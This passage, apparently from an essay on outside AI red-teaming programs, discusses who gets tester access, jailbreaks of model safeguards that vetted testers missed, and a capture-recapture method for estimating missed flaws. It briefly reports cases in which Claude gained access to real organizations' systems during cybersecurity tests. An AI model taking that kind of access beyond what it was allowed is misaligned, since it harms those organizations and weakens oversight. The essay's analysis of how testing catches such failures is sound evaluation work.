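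More evaluators would also help. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specializes in biosecurity, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be a less comfortable choice than a longtime partner, because it publicly criticized commercial safeguards after they blocked its investigation of the July break-in. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, considers expertise and repeatable tests as important as access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody else can fully repeat the November assessment, because most of its key evidence is secret.

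### Flaws that chosen testers miss

There is little evidence about who gets into these programs. In its description of the credits, OpenAI doesn't list how many people apply or how many are accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether it favors well-known universities. The published rules exclude some people. For example, independent researchers can't get OpenAI's credits, and doctoral students can't join its ChatGPT program.

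It is also unclear how much the chosen testers miss. After internal and outside red teaming, Anthropic concluded in the system card that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Within three days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak that contributed to the government's shutdown. This suggests that new testers can quickly find flaws that the chosen ones missed. But Amazon has far more expertise than most customers, and people disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreaks are further evidence that testers miss flaws, since he found them in leading models already on the market.

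Sometimes a company finds its own mistakes because it has to show its records to someone else. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were gathering transcripts for METR in August when they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without METR's review, Anthropic might not have found the fourth case then.

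To estimate how many flaws its chosen testers miss, a company could have a second group, open to anyone, test the same model separately. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Suppose the chosen testers find 20 flaws and the open group finds 15, including six that the chosen testers also found. The chosen testers have then found 40% of the open group's flaws. If they found the same share of all flaws, there are about 50 in total (20 / 0.4). The two groups together have found 29, so about 21 remain.

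The true number would probably be higher, because both groups are likely to find the easiest flaws. The company would also have to promise not to suspend anyone in the open group during the trial, or the people most worried about losing their accounts would stay away.
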